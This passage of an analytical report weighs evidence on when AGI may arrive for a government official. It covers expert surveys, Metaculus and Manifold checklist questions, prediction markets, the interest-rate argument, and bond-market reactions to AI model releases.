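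The other explanation is that the survey questions concern something harder to achieve than what any indicator measures. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A model that could complete week-long software tasks would still not meet this definition if it were a mediocre negotiator or teacher.

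The panel's headline date of 2050 is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens. Together, these answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. They also imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, because the experts put a quarter of their conditional probability before then.

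A poll that used a looser definition of AGI produced a much earlier date. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The median respondent therefore expected it within three to five years. The poll was small and its sample differed from LEAP's, so the definition may not explain all of the roughly two-decade difference.

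A strict target can explain why a survey's date is far away, but not why the HLMI date moved by one year over six years and then by 13 years in little more than one year, since the definition stayed the same. Researchers may have responded slowly to the evidence and then corrected suddenly, or they may have responded sensibly to ChatGPT because they learned much more from it than from earlier systems. The same-question results are better evidence that researchers respond slowly, but they concern test scores, and nobody knows how much a faster rise in test scores should bring forward the expected date of a machine that can do everything.

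The official therefore has good reason to raise a panel's forecasts of next year's test scores, or to replace them with a recent trend, but much less reason to shift its AGI date by the same proportion. An AGI date is also not a forecast of when AI research will be automated.

### Reading the same charts

LEAP's panellists follow METR's results, and the question about the 80% horizon gave them the latest figure as a starting point. If the panel's dates move closer while the time horizon rises, the official therefore doesn't have two independent sources that agree. If she took the panel's probability and then multiplied the odds by a likelihood ratio for the same rise in the horizon, she would count METR's chart twice. She made the same mistake with her three capability signs, but it is harder to spot here because the panel's forecasts are presented as expert opinion.

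She can avoid most of it by using the survey as her starting probability and updating only on evidence that appeared after people answered. For AI Impacts' latest survey, that means evidence since December 2024. The cutoff is less clear for LEAP's eighth survey, because the Mythos result came out three days before the survey closed. Some panellists could have seen the result before answering, and others had already answered.

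A survey adds most when respondents know something missing from the public charts, such as unpublished results inside an AI company. Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have seen stronger evidence, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies. To find out which, the official would have to ask the company researchers what they had seen, then treat each answer as an indicator with its own likelihood ratio.

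## Comparison with prediction markets, crowd platforms and asset prices

A survey can be out of date by the time it is published, as AI Impacts' latest one was. Market prices and crowd forecasts change daily, and the official can look up most of them for free. These prices and forecasts come from four kinds of source.

On a real-money market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. At a price of 40 cents, traders expect to profit by buying if they think the event is more than 40% likely and by selling if they think it is less likely. The price therefore settles near a probability, with more weight on the views of people who bet more. Manifold works similarly but uses play money. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities or ranges of dates instead of trading, and earn points for accuracy. The site combines their answers into a community forecast.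 People who trade bonds and shares aren't answering a question about AI, so an economist needs a model to infer their beliefs about it from prices.

Real-money prices on AGI are scarce. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and that Polymarket traders gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. The two prices are for different events and dates. The article also misreports the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers as 2040 instead of 2047, so its other figures need checking.

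### Two questions that are really checklists

The longest-running crowd forecasts of general AI are on Metaculus. In January 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) asked Metaculus users to predict the date. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* lists the criteria, all of which a single system has to meet. The question was still open in July 2026, so the verdicts below are rough judgements.

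| Requirement | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that is no longer held | Arguably |
| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to | Probably |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The ability, yes; the limit on training data is doubtful |
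| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play | No well-known demonstration |
| Be unified enough to explain its answers and describe its progress in the game | Probably, but untested on the game |

Some of these items are outdated. AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, so school mathematics is no obstacle. But a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and could fail the SAT item for that reason alone. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

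The harder Metaculus question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies its criteria. The first is a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to catch the system out using text, images and audio. The system must also have general robotic skills, and the blog Forecasting AI Futures gives the example of assembling a model Ferrari. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) summarises the remaining criteria as a collection of knowledge tests. Current models can probably pass those, but robotics looks much further off, since the robot model that moved Alan Thompson's countdown in July 2026 screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts.

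### Why the date moved away

For three years, the median Metaculus forecast has put weakly general AI about two years away. The oldest forecast in the table comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and the others from dated copies of Metaculus pages.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Months away | Median for first general AI |
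|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 | October 2032 |

The median moved about 25 years closer between early 2020 and July 2023. It moved 16 months further away between August 2025 and July 2026, although the best models improved on almost every measure in that time.

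Part of this shift comes from the passage of time alone. In August 2025 the crowd put a 25% chance on arrival by early January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Interpolating between those dates puts more than a third of the probability before late July 2026. If forecasters had learned only that nothing had qualified by then, their new median would have fallen in 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so they seem to have become more optimistic about the remaining years. This calculation is rough because the question can resolve to a past date and some users rarely revise their forecasts.

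One neglected item could also keep the date two years away. Suppose that current systems could meet every requirement, but someone still has to teach one of them Montezuma's Revenge and publish the result, and the chance of this happening in any year is 30%. Until it happens, the median stays about 23 months away, however capable the models become. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, at least one trader explained a bet on "no" by pointing to the game and the requirement for a unified system.

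Forecasts for the harder question support this explanation. Their median date moved about eight months closer between October 2025 and July 2026, while the median date for the easier question moved ten months further away. General pessimism about AI would have pushed both dates back.

A third possibility is that unpaid forecasters do not try very hard. Metaculus users can list "key factors", which are indicators for a question, and vote on how much they matter. In October 2025, on the page for Anthony's question, a war over Taiwan had 27 votes, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22, and agents that reliably complete more than 50 steps had one.

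The official should therefore not read the later date as evidence that AI has slowed down. A checklist that requires every item is complete only when the last item is met. She would learn more from a separate forecast for each item.

### Pairing an indicator with an outcome

Metaculus also hosts questions that link indicators to an outcome. In August 2024 it opened a series based on the conditional trees that McCaslin and colleagues developed. Forecasters estimate the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and the probability that each of four indicators will appear. In four "conditional pairs", they also estimate the probability of the outcome if an indicator appears and if it does not.

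A conditional pair contains everything needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose a crowd gives an indicator a 20% chance, and gives the outcome a 6% chance with the indicator and 1% without it. The overall chance of the outcome should then be

0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2%.

If the same crowd answered 5% to the plain question, its forecasts are inconsistent. If it answered 2%, the indicator multiplies the odds by about 3.1. The official could therefore take likelihood ratios from a crowd instead of estimating them herself, but they would still be opinions about the indicator rather than a record of how it had performed.

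Few markets offer conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a market has to refund everyone if the condition is not met, and that such questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. AI forecasting systems could answer these questions instead, since they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested an earlier generation of them on conditional questions, they did significantly worse. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the newer systems were still behind superforecasters.

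A conditional forecast also does not show that the indicator causes the outcome. This matters to a minister who wants to know whether a law would help, but the official only needs the indicator to help predict the outcome.

### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond prices already reflect a forecast of AI. They consider two scenarios, one in which AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction. Expecting either one should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

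The argument starts from the fact that people prefer steady consumption to feast and famine. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more. The simplest version is known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*.

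Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A 30-year rate averages over the whole period, so it should rise well before the growth starts.

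Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while growth would raise profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on bonds. They find that higher real interest rates have been followed by higher growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and they get similar results using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. However, none of those economies grew at close to 30%.

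In their original post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) takes the first view and cites a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 and a one-year rate of 1.2%. The one-year rate is weak evidence because it mostly reflects what investors expect over the next year.

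The 30-year rate has since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He concluded that market prices did not reflect much confidence that 30% growth would come soon.

How much confidence would show up in the rate? Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, point out that "doom" and "bliss" (abundance without limit) affect a bond in the same way, because its payment is of no use to anyone in either case. If investors give these outcomes a combined probability *P* before the bond matures in *h* years, they will pay only 1 − *P* of the usual price. The yearly interest rate then rises by about

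(1 − *P*)^(−1/*h*) − 1.

| Chance of doom or bliss within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 8.0 |

The effect of a 10% chance would be indistinguishable from the other things that move interest rates. If AI were the only reason for the rise from 1.6% to 2.75%, the rise would correspond to a chance of about 29% within 30 years. But AI is certainly not the only reason. Halperin thinks monetary policy probably explains the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing by AI companies is probably pushing rates up too. The bond market is therefore good evidence against near-certainty of a transformation soon, but it is consistent with a probability large enough to worry a government.

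Other objections concern the model. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought new goods worth waiting for, such as treatments that extend life, people might save more to afford them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds a reason for rates to rise further. If people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control, competition for wealth pushes one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it, a difference that would be easy to detect.

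For the official, the main difficulty is that long-term interest rates reflect expected economic growth, not AI milestones themselves. AI could automate AI research in 2028 without raising growth for years, and there would then be little reason for rates to move.

### Bond prices when new models appear

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI should move bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how interest rates on US government bonds changed around each release, then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

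Long-term rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the releases. The change was statistically significant in the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it (*p* = .039, corrected for testing many bonds), but not with 30 days on either side (*p* = .132).

Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts to measure the news about AI progress around each release. The median date for the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Interest rates fell significantly only around those 17 releases (*p* = .007 for the shorter period). Good news about AI progress was therefore associated with *lower* rates, contrary to the interest-rate argument.

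Under a simple model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Neither is an obvious reaction to faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as AI's gains going to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling rates are bad news for AI optimists. Related work that Andrews and Farboodi cite attributes falling rates to AI improving the government's finances and making its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, and corporate bond rates fell too.

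The results also depend on which releases are studied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 models, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Rates fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases, rose by about as much around the open ones, and barely changed on average across both. Björkegren also found that the direction in which the Metaculus date had moved made no meaningful difference, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's later result. He calculates that their first estimates implied a total fall of 1.5 percentage points in two years, a large effect for a series of product launches.

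Both studies rely on a few dozen events whose time windows overlap, and researchers had to decide which companies and releases to count. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, and when they leave out any single release. The evidence suggests that bond investors react to AI news, but the official cannot yet use it to estimate a milestone's date from an interest rate.

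### Investment as a forecast

Companies that build data centres are also betting on AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that spending by five large American technology companies will rise about sevenfold between 2022 and 2027. To expect at least to break even, the companies must believe that the productivity of the AI sector will rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. That rise alone would add about 5 percentage points to American economic output by 2030.

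For their higher estimates, which go up to 58 points, Wachter and Wachter assume that further jumps of the same size may follow. They chose the probability of those jumps to fit the range of forecasts from the AI industry, so the highest estimates partly reflect those forecasts.

The spending figures have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues value investment as a signal because investors have "skin in the game". But the people who spend the most on AI also make some of the boldest claims about it, and they need others to believe those claims to raise money. Each company's spending also depends partly on other companies' forecasts. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on computing capacity promised to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the official counted OpenAI's stated goals, OpenAI's contracts and Amazon's construction as three separate signs, she could be counting one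 company's expectations three times.

Heavy spending can also make sense to people who think AGI is unlikely. A company may invest because a small chance of a huge profit is worth the cost, or because it fears losing customers to a rival. Investment by American telecommunications companies peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, just before a crash. AI investment was 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and would reach 2.4% in 2026 if companies spend as planned.

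Wachter and Wachter's model could also explain why interest rates are low even though investors are confident. Long-term growth in the model averages about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. Because growth is so uncertain, people save as a precaution, which cancels most of the effect that Chow and colleagues describe. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against 7% growth than against 30% growth.

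### Why distant prices are unreliable

Market prices are less reliable for distant deadlines because traders have less reason to correct them. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within nine years, and a trader who thinks the chance is 20% could earn 4% a year on a government bond. Since 70 cents in the bond would grow to $1 by the deadline, she would buy "yes" only below 14 cents and bet on "no" only if "yes" cost more than 44 cents. She would have no reason to trade at any price in between. Markets that pay interest on the money tied up in a bet reduce this problem.

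Few people trade on distant questions. The Manifold copy of the "first general AI" question had 23 traders and an expected date in 2036, about four years after the Metaculus median. Part of that gap may come from comparing an average with a median, since a small chance of arrival near the end of the century makes the average later.

Some winning bets would also be worthless. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and points won on Metaculus would be worthless too. A forecaster who cares about her score has no reason to put the probability much above zero, whatever she believes.

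These problems mostly disappear for questions that close within a year. In June 2026 Metaculus had a question on what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of model performance, would be on 31 August. That question had 109 forecasters, compared with about 1,700 for the one on weakly general AI. People prefer to forecast the milestone they care about, even though they would learn much sooner from the smaller question who is good at forecasting.

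No study seems to have scored an indicator set against a market or crowd platform on the same AI questions, although a dedicated search might find one. The official could run the comparison herself. For each short-term question, she would record her indicator set's forecast and the crowd's forecast at the same moment, then score both forecasts and their average when the question closes. If the average scores better than the crowd alone, her indicators contain information the crowd has missed, even if their own forecast scores worse than the crowd's.
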